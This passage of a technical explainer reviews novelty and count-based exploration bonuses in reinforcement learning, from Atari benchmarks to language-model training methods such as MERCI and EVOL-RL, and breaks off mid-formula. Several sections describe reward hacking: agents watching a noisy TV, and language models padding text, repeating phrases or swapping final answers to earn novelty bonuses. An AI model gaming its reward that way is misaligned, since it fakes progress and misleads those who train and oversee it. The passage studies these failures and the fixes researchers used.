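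Hashing worked well on some games and poorly on others. *#Exploration* reports that it raised the average score on *Frostbite* from 2,869 to as much as 5,214, compared with 1,450 for pseudo-counts. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 0 with raw pixels and 238 with hand-designed features, compared with 3,439 for pseudo-counts. Tang and colleagues attribute gaps like this partly to their learning algorithm, which did not reuse old experience.

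Two years later, random network distillation averaged 8,152 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same algorithm scored 2,497 without a bonus, and the average human scored 4,753. Most of these runs used nearly two billion frames, so the score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, and these still found more than half the rooms. They picked up objects that earned points but, unlike agents rewarded for certainty, had no incentive to keep doing so once it became repetitive, so their scores were not consistently high.

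After that, the standard version of the game was no longer useful for comparing exploration methods. Lobel and colleagues found that coin-flip counting, random network distillation and a density model performed about equally well on it. Coin-flip counting did better than random network distillation only when the researchers increased how often the agent's previous action repeated at random. Novelty bonuses also became components of larger agents, such as Agent57 (2020), which beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

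### Lifetime counts and episode counts

Training usually consists of many episodes, each ending when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. A *lifetime* count (often called a global count) continues across all episodes, while an *episodic* count resets to zero with each new one.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) gives an example with several corridors, only one of which ends in a reward. An episode is just long enough to walk down one corridor. With episodic counts, every corridor earns the same bonus, so the agent can walk down the same empty one every episode. With lifetime counts, the bonus in that corridor shrinks until another corridor's bonus is larger, and the agent eventually finds the reward.

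Lifetime counts can mislead the agent when the map changes between episodes. An agent that has often visited the top-left corner of one map has no reason to avoid the top-left corner of another. Henaff and colleagues tested this with position-based bonuses in a game where the agent must cross several rooms with lava walls. The highest possible reward is about 1.

| Number of different maps | Lifetime count | Episodic count |
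|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The result also depends on what the program counts. When it counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifetime bonus reached 0.99 even with a new map every episode, while the episodic bonus reached only 0.59. Unlike a position, a message such as "The door opens!" means progress on any map.

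Henaff and colleagues multiplied the lifetime and episodic bonuses in four settings and got at least 0.83 in each. In a second set of experiments, with bonuses that didn't rely on counts, adding the two gave no meaningful improvement over the episodic bonus alone. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the lifetime bonus shrinks during training while the episodic bonus does not, so the episodic bonus comes to dominate the sum.

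Episodic bonuses do not have to use counts. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes bonuses that reward the first visit to a state within an episode from those that reward distance from the states already visited. The first kind is simple and does not reward repeat visits, but it becomes inefficient in complex, random environments. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the added reward will not change which policy is best, but resetting the counts does not give a bonus this guarantee. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two episodic bonuses, E3B and NovelD, lack the required form and so may change the best policy.

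Designers must also choose whether the agent should value bonuses it could collect after the current episode ends. Burda and colleagues found that agents explored more rooms when it did, perhaps because a "game over" no longer meant losing all future bonuses. They counted task rewards only within the current episode, because otherwise an agent might collect a familiar, easy reward near the start, end the game deliberately and repeat this forever.

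### Adding a bonus to a certainty reward

We can add a bonus for the learner in the earlier examples, which picks one item per turn and receives a certainty reward of $1 - H_{t+1}$. The common item stays at 99/1 and gives a reward of 0.92. Suppose the only other item is a hard one that stays at 70/30 for at least its first fifty looks and gives a reward of 0.12. The gap $g$ between the two rewards is then 0.80. Each look at an item also earns a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of looks at that item so far, including the current one.

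If the learner always chooses the higher immediate payoff, it takes its $k$-th look at the hard item only when

$$0.12 + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{k}} \;\ge\; 0.92 + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_{\text{common}}}} .$$

The last term is always positive, so $\beta/\sqrt{k}$ must be greater than $g$. Rearranging gives

$$k < \left(\frac{\beta}{g}\right)^2 .$$

With $\beta = 2$ the limit is 6.25, so the learner looks at the hard item at most six times, however long it runs. A seventh look would earn a bonus of 0.76, which is less than the gap. If both counts start at zero, the six looks come after 2, 10, 31, about 100, about 450 and about 15,000 looks at the common item.

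If the hard item needs fifty looks before this learner's belief starts to improve, the learner gives up long before then. Doubling $\beta$ allows four times as many looks, and reaching fifty would take a $\beta$ of about 5.7. But the designer rarely knows in advance how many looks an item needs.

Over 10,000 looks at the common item, the certainty reward adds up to 9,200 and the bonus to about 400. Viteri and colleagues show the same pattern for a pseudo-count bonus in an environment with four possible observations. The total bonus grows without limit, but the average per step falls to zero. A fading bonus therefore delays the learner's return to the familiar item but does not prevent it.

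With episodic counts, the limit of six applies to each episode separately. In episodes of 100 turns, the learner looks at the hard item three times per episode, or 300 times in 100 episodes. With a lifetime count, it would look five times over the same 10,000 turns.

Changing the lasting reward to one for reducing uncertainty removes the limit. Neither item then gives any reward while the learner's beliefs are not changing, so the gap between their rewards is zero. The bonus alone determines which item the learner looks at, and the learner divides its looks equally between the two.

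### When fading does no harm

The outcome is also different if new items never run out. Suppose each new item is like those in the earlier examples, where a first look moves the belief from 50/50 to 90/10. With $\beta = 2$, that look gives a reward of 0.53 plus a bonus of 2, or 2.53. The common item soon gives little more than 0.92, so the learner keeps choosing new items as long as they last.

But the learner may not learn much about any of the items. A second look at the same item yields an average reward of 2.15, less than a first look at another, so the learner looks at each item once and leaves it at 90/10. With $\beta = 0.5$, a second look yields slightly more than a first look at a new item, 1.09 compared with 1.03. A pseudo-count that treats each new item as similar to the old ones will reduce the bonus even if the supply of new items is endless.

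A bonus added to a task reward is supposed to fade. Suppose the 0.92 and 0.12 are the average payouts of two slot machines. By the same calculation, the agent plays the worse machine at most six times and then stays with the better one, which is what the designer wants. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, objects that rewards for novelty and prediction error vanish and so give no lasting incentive to explore. That matters if the bonus runs out before the agent has found the task reward. Burda and colleagues describe these temporary rewards as stepping stones to nearby new states, and say the agent has to learn to exploit the rewards before they disappear.

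## Where do exploration bonuses fail?

Exploration bonuses fail when an agent can find novelty without learning anything useful, or when the bonus in one place runs out before the agent has explored what lies beyond that place. Researchers have fixed several of these failures, but the fixes often cause other problems or require the designer to know in advance what matters.

### Endless random images

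A bonus for prediction error should shrink as the agent learns, but it can't if the agent is watching something random. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The agent can never predict every pixel, so it keeps watching. In the better-known noisy-TV problem, the agent has a remote control, and every random picture earns it another bonus. If the bonus is the surprise in bits, even a perfect predictor keeps earning about 10 bits per look from a TV with 1,000 equally likely pictures.

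*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested a curiosity bonus in a maze with nine rooms. Agents with the bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time, and agents without it never found the goal. The researchers then added a TV and an action that changed its channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

The 2017 paper proposed predicting only features that the agent can affect or that can affect the agent. A program learns these features by guessing, from two successive observations, which action the agent took. Moving leaves don't help with the guess, so the program ignores them. But this method does not filter out a TV that the agent controls, because a change of channel reveals that the agent pressed the button.

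Whether a count bonus fades depends on what the TV shows and what the program counts. Suppose an agent has watched 1,000 pictures from one spot. If the TV has only ten pictures, the agent has seen each about 100 times, and a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ has fallen to $0.1\beta$. If every picture is new, the bonus is still $\beta$. If the program counts visits to the agent's position instead, the bonus is about $0.03\beta$ in both cases. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) draws a similar contrast between a TV with a few preset images and one that never runs out of new ones.

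*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several bonuses on a 30 × 30 grid. In the left half, each square always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the right half, each visit produces a new random pattern. After 35,000 steps, the paper measured how well the agent's model predicted the left half. Guessing grey for every pixel gives an error of 7.07.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error | Late steps in the learnable half |
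|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Low visit count of the square | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 1.86 | 70.9% |

Random network distillation was among the best methods when given the position as input, but nearly the worst when given the pattern. Its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the input, but the noisy squares keep producing patterns it has never trained on.

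The agent rewarded using visit counts spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the random walker did, yet its error was more than twice as high. Bhaskara and Wang blame the high error on the time it spent on noisy squares. But a simpler version of their method spent only 32% of its late steps in the learnable half and still reached an error of 1.91. Something else probably hurt the count agent, so its result is weak evidence against counts in general. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work which found that agents using counts reliably avoided noisy TVs in small grid worlds.

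Rewarding a fall in error resembles rewarding a reduction in uncertainty, but it did worse than moving at random. The reward compares the model's error on a random pattern before and after training on that same pattern. If the model guesses 0.5 for a pixel that turns out to be 1, and training moves the guess to 0.6, the error on that pixel falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The next pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average error is still 0.5, and the agent has been rewarded even though the model's predictions are no better on average.

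### Subtracting the noise

One fix is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next observation and its variance, then reward the squared error minus the predicted variance. For a random pixel, the best guess is 0.5, and the squared error and variance are both 0.25, so the reward is zero. In their grid worlds with a noisy TV, agents with this reward explored widely, while agents rewarded for prediction error alone did not. Bhaskara and Wang use a second network to estimate the error that will remain after training. Its estimate for the noisy squares was within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the main model had learned the other half.

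*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes rewarding learning progress. The reward is a network's estimate of what the previous model's error would have been, minus the current model's error. The current model has not yet trained on the observation, which avoids the false progress described above. In one test, an agent drove a car in a hilly landscape and could choose an action that replaced its observation with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited.

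| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error in features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but without noise it covered less than several other methods. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and its coverage varied by about 15 points between them. Subtracting the predicted variance, which had worked in the grid worlds, did badly here even without noise.

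Oh, Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for errors in reconstructing an observation from a compressed code, to which they add noise. They expected rapidly fluctuating noise to suit environments with a noisy TV, and smoothly changing noise to suit environments with rare rewards. The best setting depended on the environment, so a designer would need to know beforehand which problem the agent will face.

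### Levels that never repeat

Exact counts can fail even without randomness during play. If a game generates a new level for every episode, or shows a running clock, the agent may never see the same state twice. Every count is then 1, and every step earns the same bonus. If reaching the goal ends the episode, this constant bonus rewards the agent for taking longer to get there.

Henaff and colleagues avoided this by counting only the agent's position or the game's text messages. Lifetime counts of positions still failed when the map kept changing, but episodic counts of positions and lifetime counts of messages worked. Henaff and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the same positions or messages are valuable on every map. A lifetime bonus sends the agent to each position until the bonus there runs out. If the goal then moves to one of those positions, the agent has no incentive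 to go back.

Episodic bonuses can fail when the map is the same in every episode. On one fixed map with several dead-end corridors, the episodic bonus achieved only 0.10, while the lifetime bonus achieved 0.96. In tests with images, the episodic bonus worked well and the lifetime bonuses did poorly in simulated houses that changed between episodes, but the reverse was true in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has the same map every time.

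The episodic bonus in these image tests, E3B, replaces the count with a measure of how unusual an observation's features are. If $\phi$ is the list of features, the bonus is

$$b = \phi^\top \Big(\sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \phi ,$$

where the sum covers earlier observations in the episode, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the agent has seen $(1, 0)$ nine times. Another $(1, 0)$ earns 0.1 and a first $(0, 1)$ earns 1. A first $(0.6, 0.8)$ earns 0.68, because it partly resembles what the agent has already seen. An exact count would treat it as completely new.

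Multiplying E3B by a lifetime bonus from random network distillation significantly raised the median score across 16 tasks with generated levels. In the simulated houses, the combined bonus beat the lifetime bonus but not E3B alone.

### Unfinished areas that the agent abandons

A fading bonus can draw an agent away from an area it has only partly explored, a problem *Go-Explore* (2019) calls *detachment*. In the paper's example, an agent explores part of a west maze, then switches to an east maze and uses up the bonuses there. The west maze still has plenty to find at the edge of the explored area, but the path there no longer gives a bonus.

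An agent with perfect memory would still return to the west, because the largest remaining bonuses are there. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) therefore attributes detachment to distance combined with forgetting. While the agent trains in the east, its network can lose the information that going west is worthwhile.

An agent that remembers how to reach a place may still fail to get there if it keeps exploring on the way, a problem known as *derailment*. If a route requires 50 exact moves and exploring makes the agent get each one wrong 5% of the time, it completes the route on only 8% of attempts.

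Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (*First return, then explore*, 2020) address both problems by storing the states the agent has reached. Their program picks a promising stored state, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. After further training to cope with random disturbances, their agents averaged 43,791 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with a previous best of 11,618. On *Pitfall*, where earlier agents had scored nothing under the same test conditions, they averaged 6,954.

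Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a count bonus on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. The count-based agent grouped states the same way as Go-Explore and trained for a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. It never earned the task reward. It got bonuses for touching the object but did not learn to grasp it reliably, which they attribute to derailment.

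They present detachment and derailment as a hypothesis, and the programs they compared differed in several ways at once. In the main experiments, their program returned to a stored state by restoring a saved copy of the simulator, which is impossible with a physical robot, though they also built a version that finds its own way back. In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) isolated one part of the method by running the same algorithm with and without exploration after the return. Exploring after the return helped agents reach more varied states and perform better.

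Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD* (2021), instead reward the agent for crossing from a familiar state $s$ to an unfamiliar state $s'$:

$$r = \max\big(\text{novelty}(s') - \alpha\,\text{novelty}(s),\ 0\big).$$

In one of their examples, a path inside the explored area passes through states with novelties of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Another path leads outside the area, through states with novelties of 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. An ordinary novelty bonus gives the inside path a slightly higher total, 3.5 compared with 3.4. With $\alpha = 1$, the difference reward gives the inside path 0 and the outside path 1.9.

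As with other clipped rewards, the agent could collect this one in a loop by crossing the boundary repeatedly until the novelty wore off. Zhang and colleagues therefore reward only the first visit to a state in each episode. Performance dropped without this rule.

They also tested agents in four corridors of 40, 10, 30 and 10 squares. An agent with random network distillation made about 70,000 visits to one short corridor and 200 to the longest. The difference reward divided visits almost equally among the corridors, much more so than a count bonus did. But equal division is a questionable aim when one corridor is four times as long as another. Averaged over the runs, the count-based agent visited each square between about 770 and 1,650 times, depending on the corridor, compared with about 650 to 2,900 times for the agent with the difference reward and exact counts. The count-based agent's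 visits varied widely between runs, however, so it may still have neglected some corridors in any one run.

### Gains that do not carry over to other games

Bonuses became popular largely because of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but different teams tested them with different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested all the bonuses with the same algorithm, Rainbow, and 200 million frames of training. They compared the bonuses with *epsilon-greedy*, an older method in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

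On *Montezuma's Revenge*, epsilon-greedy did poorly, while the bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and one of them, pseudo-counts, reached about 5,000. But on five of the six hard games tested, the bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy. On easier games, random network distillation and the 2017 curiosity bonus only matched epsilon-greedy, and pseudo-counts did worse than it in every game but one. The test of random network distillation left out other techniques that had contributed to its original success.

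In the full study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to the whole Atari set and reached the same conclusions. Training for a billion frames did not help any of the methods on the hard games. The researchers suggest that recent gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* may be due more to improvements in the learning algorithms than to the bonuses.

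*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* reported that a curiosity bonus improved scores on four of five games with rare rewards, but it used only three runs per game. On one of the four, *Venture*, the average of 416 had a standard error of 416, which means only one run scored any points. On *Private Eye*, the bonus reduced the average from 5,020 to 3,037.

Experiments often use too few runs. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) compared eight standard algorithms in 14 simple environments. When every environment counted equally, the usual confidence intervals were reliable only with more than 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment. Small differences between bonuses over three to five runs are therefore weak evidence that one is better. A fall from 0.99 to 0.00, as in the test with changing maps, is much harder to attribute to chance.

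### Too much weight on the bonus

A large bonus can make an agent postpone a task it already knows how to do. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 per turn, and each of 1,000 empty rooms gives a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to that room. If we ignore any bonus on the task itself, the agent prefers an empty room until it has visited that room about $\beta^2$ times. With $\beta = 2$, it spends about 4,000 turns in empty rooms before settling on the task. With $\beta = 10$, it spends about 100,000, and if new rooms never run out, it never settles.

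Some bonuses don't fade even after the agent has explored every room. Zhang and colleagues point to rewards for large changes in the agent's internal description of a state. Opening a door always causes such a change, so an agent can keep earning this reward by opening doors.

Programmers often divide a bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady, which can also prevent the bonus from fading. If every bonus and the standard deviation both fall to a tenth of their former size, the scaled bonus is as large as before compared with the task reward.

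The evidence that the bonus's weight matters in practice is mostly indirect. Ali Taïga and colleagues thought pseudo-counts did worse on easy games because the bonus distorted the reward. They had initially tuned their settings only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but in the full study they also tuned them for easy games, and their conclusions did not change. A poorly chosen weight therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the automatic weighting of Chen and colleagues addresses only the part due to weight.

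### What counts as the same item

Every novelty bonus depends on a rule for deciding whether two items are the same. If the rule is too fine, trivial variation earns the bonus. For example, a panel with 20 light switches has more than a million possible patterns, so an agent that counts patterns can keep flicking switches and see a new state almost every time. The panel isn't random, and the agent may learn nothing from it after the first few switches.

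If the rule for grouping frames is too coarse, the agent misses real differences. Ecoffet and colleagues note that giving every frame its own group is inefficient, and that putting all frames in one group prevents exploration. Their program shrinks each frame to a small, blurry image, groups frames whose images match, and regularly adjusts how much it shrinks them.

A designer who knows the game can get much higher scores by telling the program which differences between states matter. When Ecoffet and colleagues grouped states by room, position, level and keys, their average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from 43,791 to 1,731,645. On *Pitfall*, grouping by room and position raised the average from 6,954 to 102,571.

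*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that bonuses lowered the score in *Q\*bert*. The predictor adapted too slowly after a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state earned a similar bonus. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compares four intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds. Rewards based on visit counts led to the best exploration when the agent received a simple code for each square, but performance fell sharply when it received colour images, which the program hashed before counting. A reward for varied actions was less affected because it does not depend on recognising states.

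### Novelty as another proxy reward

Novelty, like certainty, is a proxy for learning, and an agent can sometimes find novelty more easily than it can learn. *BAMDP Shaping* therefore describes watching the noisy TV as reward hacking.

A count bonus can stop the learner in the earlier examples from returning to a familiar item, yet still leave it learning nothing. The learner's certainty reward, $1 - H_{t+1}$, is 0.92 for looking at the common item. Suppose a machine also offers it a new coin-toss question every turn, and the learner remains at 50/50 after each look. The certainty reward for these questions is 0, so without a bonus the learner ignores the machine. With a count bonus of $\beta = 2$, each question earns 2 because it is new, while the common item earns 0.92 plus a shrinking bonus. The learner soon prefers the machine and stays there permanently.

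A bonus works when useful behaviour is the easiest way to find novelty. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* trained agents on 48 Atari games with no task reward, and they outscored random players in about 70% of them. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks produces increasingly complicated patterns, and losing returns the agent to a familiar start, so an agent that seeks surprise also plays well. In *Pong*, the agent learned to keep the ball in play for longer, but its score levelled off, apparently because long rallies were an easier source of surprise than winning points.

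The agent also needs to revisit the same states often enough for their bonuses to shrink, and to be able to return to areas it hasn't finished exploring. Even then, a bonus is worth adding only if simpler exploration rarely finds the task reward. *Montezuma's Revenge* suits bonuses unusually well because its map never changes, random actions almost never earn points, and a player has to reach new rooms to keep scoring.

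## Do novelty terms work when the learner is a language model?

Novelty terms have improved language models in most experiments so far, mainly by preserving more of the correct solutions that a model can find when it tries a problem repeatedly. But a model can produce novel text that is irrelevant to the problem, so the successful designs limit the reward for novelty. Models that write their own practice questions have a similar weakness, because they can reword an old problem and present it as new.

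### What to count when every answer is new

Long answers, like frames of a video game, almost never repeat exactly. If a 500-token solution has just 50 places where the model is equally likely to write either of two tokens, there are about a quadrillion possible versions, so nearly every version that appears would have a count of 1.

The program therefore has to treat some different texts as the same. It can group them by the model's internal state while writing, by the meaning of the reasoning, or by the final answer. Final answers are the easiest to count. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per maths question on average, even over many attempts.

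Most studies of novelty in language models report *pass@k*, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each question has a pass@16 of 81%. A model that always solves the same 20% of questions and no others is more accurate on a single attempt, but its pass@16 is only 20%.

### Counting internal states

*Count Counts* describes MERCI, which applies coin-flip counting to a model's reasoning. A second copy of the language model processes each solution, and a small network attached to it estimates how familiar the copy's internal state is at every token, using 20 coin flips per visit. The researchers first trained this network on solutions from the untrained model, so that it started with a rough estimate of which text was common.

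The bonus is supposed to measure uncertainty about the total reward for a solution. Adding a token changes the text in a fully predictable way, so only the rewards are uncertain. If the errors in the reward estimates at different steps are independent, their variances add. Over $H$ steps with a variance of 1 each, the total variance is $H$ and the typical error is $\sqrt{H}$. Adding the typical errors instead would give $H$, as if every error went in the same direction.

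For a 400-token solution, the first method gives 20 and the second 400. Quadrupling the length doubles the first figure but quadruples the second, so adding up typical errors would give the model a much stronger incentive to pad its solutions. MERCI's actual formula also divides the total variance by the solution's length before taking the square root, so length would make no difference if every token had the same variance.

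This theory applies only loosely to mathematics, where the model gets a reward for its final answer, not for each token. The novelty of the text therefore stands in for uncertainty about the reward.

They tested MERCI on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with two training methods. GRPO scores each solution relative to other solutions to the same question, and DAPO is a refinement of it. Averaged over six sets of problems, MERCI raised pass@k from 65.8% to 67.4% with GRPO and from 66.9% to 69.0% with DAPO, where $k$ ranged from 8 to 256. (The six GRPO scores without MERCI actually average 65.2%, so the first gain may be slightly larger.)

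MERCI's improvement in pass@k depends on very few problems. With GRPO, three of the six scores fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and four extra problems solved on two 30-problem competition sets account for the whole gain. With DAPO, two scores fell. Average accuracy per attempt is better evidence for MERCI because it rose on all six sets with both methods, by 1.7 points overall with GRPO and 2.7 with DAPO.

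MERCI only partly made up for the variety lost in training. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a set of queries unlike those in its training data. The untrained model had a pass@16 of 94.6%. GRPO alone reduced this to 82.9% and GRPO with MERCI to 85.6%, while the best trained version, DAPO with MERCI, reached 88.5%. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 69.0% to between 74.7% and 78.0%, but someone able to check sixteen queries would have done better with the untrained model.

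### Novelty that has nothing to do with the problem

A language model can earn a novelty bonus without reasoning in a new way. *Count Counts* lists meaningless repetition, needless blocks of code and rare characters as text that a model might produce just to earn the bonus. Repetition might earn it because, after fifty copies of a phrase, the model is probably in an internal state that the counter has rarely recorded.

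MERCI therefore filters the bonus in three steps. It keeps only the 30% of tokens in each solution with the highest bonuses (20% for database queries). From these it keeps only runs of neighbouring tokens, and drops isolated spikes. Finally, it removes the bonus from text that is irrelevant to the task. The researchers tested these choices on the maths problems with GRPO:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average pass@k |
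|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| Full MERCI | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| Adding up typical errors instead of variances | 41.9% | 66.2% |
| Without the first two filters | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| Without the filter for irrelevant text | 38.9% | 63.8% |
| Separate bonus for each token | 39.3% | 63.2% |

With the bonus but without the filter for irrelevant text, the model did worse than with no bonus. The filter relies on the designer knowing what is irrelevant. The maths model could not run code, so the researchers could safely exclude code from the bonus, but in another task code might be the solution.

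MERCI also caps the bonus. GRPO gives each solution a score for how much better or worse it is than the others, and training makes solutions with positive scores more likely. The bonus can raise a score of 1 to at most 1.5 and a score of −1 to at most −0.5, so a wrong solution can't get a positive score by being novel.

However, because the cap is proportional to the original score, a score of 0 stays at 0. If all eight attempts at a question fail, the bonus has no effect. MERCI therefore can't encourage exploration on questions the model never gets right, where it most needs a new approach.

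### Counting final answers

Training on correct answers can reduce a model's variety even on questions it has not yet solved. Song and colleagues compared models during training with untrained models that made the same number of attempts. The models in training solved questions faster at first but solved fewer overall, and they tried fewer different answers on the questions they hadn't solved. This loss of variety must have spread from the solved questions, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a question is wrong.

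Song and colleagues added a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for each final answer, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given that answer to the same question. A model could earn this bonus by keeping the same reasoning and writing a different number at the end. To prevent this "bonus hacking", they excluded the final answer from the training update, so the bonus reinforces only the reasoning before it.

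The bonus helped models solve more of the training questions, but it did not reliably improve their test scores. One try is enough to learn that an answer to a maths question is wrong, whereas a slot machine takes many plays to assess because its payouts vary. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers harms what the model learns for other questions.

Song and colleagues therefore tried subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains reward while its count is below four and loses reward once the count is above four. This consistently improved test results for both models they trained, over three runs each. When every attempt at a question is correct, they set the bonus to zero, because a negative bonus would push the model away from the familiar, correct answer.

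Another version ignores earlier attempts and penalises answers that match others in the same batch. If five of eight attempts give the same answer, each of the five loses 0.5, and an answer that appears once loses nothing. On unsolved questions, models trained this way gave 5.4 different answers per eight attempts, against 4.9 for the version with a constant and 4.8 with no bonus. They solved fewer training questions than the version with a constant, but had higher pass@k for large $k$ at the end of training.

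These two versions resemble lifetime and episodic counts, and a model could exploit either one. With counts that continue throughout training, it could give the same rare answer eight times in one batch and switch to another in the next. With the batch penalty, it could repeat the same eight different wrong answers in every batch. Song and colleagues describe both as possibilities rather than things their models did, and each version helped somewhat with both kinds of variety.

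They also analyse when counting final answers is enough. In their simplified problem, an agent chooses among $K$ slot machines, which represent ways of reasoning. Each machine leads to one of $m$ outcomes, which represent final answers. If the agent only groups machines by outcome, it may still have to try a large share of them. But if learning about one machine also changes how the agent treats others with the same outcome, the reward it loses over $T$ plays grows no faster than $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, however large $K$ is. Whether counting final answers is enough therefore depends on whether the model generalises from one solution to others that reach the same answer.

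### Adding novelty to a majority vote

MERCI and the answer counts both add a novelty term to a reward for correct answers. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead add one to the majority-vote reward, the certainty reward that eventually made models worse in He and colleagues' experiments.

Their method, EVOL-RL, converts the reasoning in each solution into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similar the solution is, on average, to others on the same side of the vote, and how similar it is to its closest match overall. Novelty is 1 minus the average of these two similarities. The program rescales it on each side of the vote to a value $u$ between 0 for the least novel solution and 1 for the most novel. The reward is

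$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,u & \text{if the answer matches the majority,} \\ -1 + 0.5\,u & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

A solution without a valid numerical answer gets −1.

The lowest reward for a majority answer is 0.5 and the highest for a minority answer is −0.5, so a minority answer can't earn as much as a majority one, however novel it is. Rescaling also stops the novelty term from fading, because the most unusual solution in each group gets the full extra 0.5 no matter how often the model has written something like it. But when all the solutions are nearly identical, the extra 0.5 may reward a trivial difference in wording.

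EVOL-RL has two further parts. One rewards the model for keeping its choice of tokens varied, and the other lets rare solutions with high rewards gain probability faster. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on either 500 or 30 problems without using the true answers, and removed one part at a time. These are the pass@16 scores on AIME25, a competition that was not in the training data:

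| Training method | 500 training problems | 30 training problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote alone | 29.9% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 34.8% | 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL without the reward for varied tokens | 34.3% | 27.8% |
| EVOL-RL without faster gains for rare solutions | 31.3% | 31.1% |
| Full EVOL-RL | 41.9% | 42.0% |

With 30 training problems, EVOL-RL beat the majority vote by 23.5 points. Without the novelty term, the gain was still 18.9 points, so most of it came from the other two parts. Novelty mattered more with 500 problems, where removing it reduced the 12-point gain by 7.1 points. On AIME24, another competition, removing it lowered the score of the model trained on 500 problems from 43.2% to 27.0%, slightly below the majority vote alone.

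Accuracy on a single attempt usually improved too. Across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests, EVOL-RL beat the majority vote by an average of 5.3 points with one attempt and 11.8 points with sixteen. Both methods first made solutions shorter and more predictable. EVOL-RL's solutions later became longer and more varied again, and its accuracy rose with them, while the majority vote showed neither change.

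A wrong majority answer still earns more than a correct minority one, but rewarding novelty may help by keeping the correct answer available for a later vote. Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one minority answer was correct when the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with the majority vote alone, but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL.

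They also prove that a small enough reward for variety leads a model to use every correct way of solving a problem without losing any accuracy. The proof assumes that the reward already identifies correct solutions, so it does not show that variety can correct a model whose majority answer is wrong. This assumption is closer to the setup of another of their experiments, in which they rewarded correct answers instead of agreement with the majority. Adding the three parts of EVOL-RL in that experiment raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME24 and 9.0 points on AIME25.

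### Models that write their own questions

As mentioned earlier, R-Zero rewards a question-writer for questions that leave a separate solver about 50% sure. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start both from the same model and have the solver attempt each maths question ten times. If $p$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the question-writer's reward is

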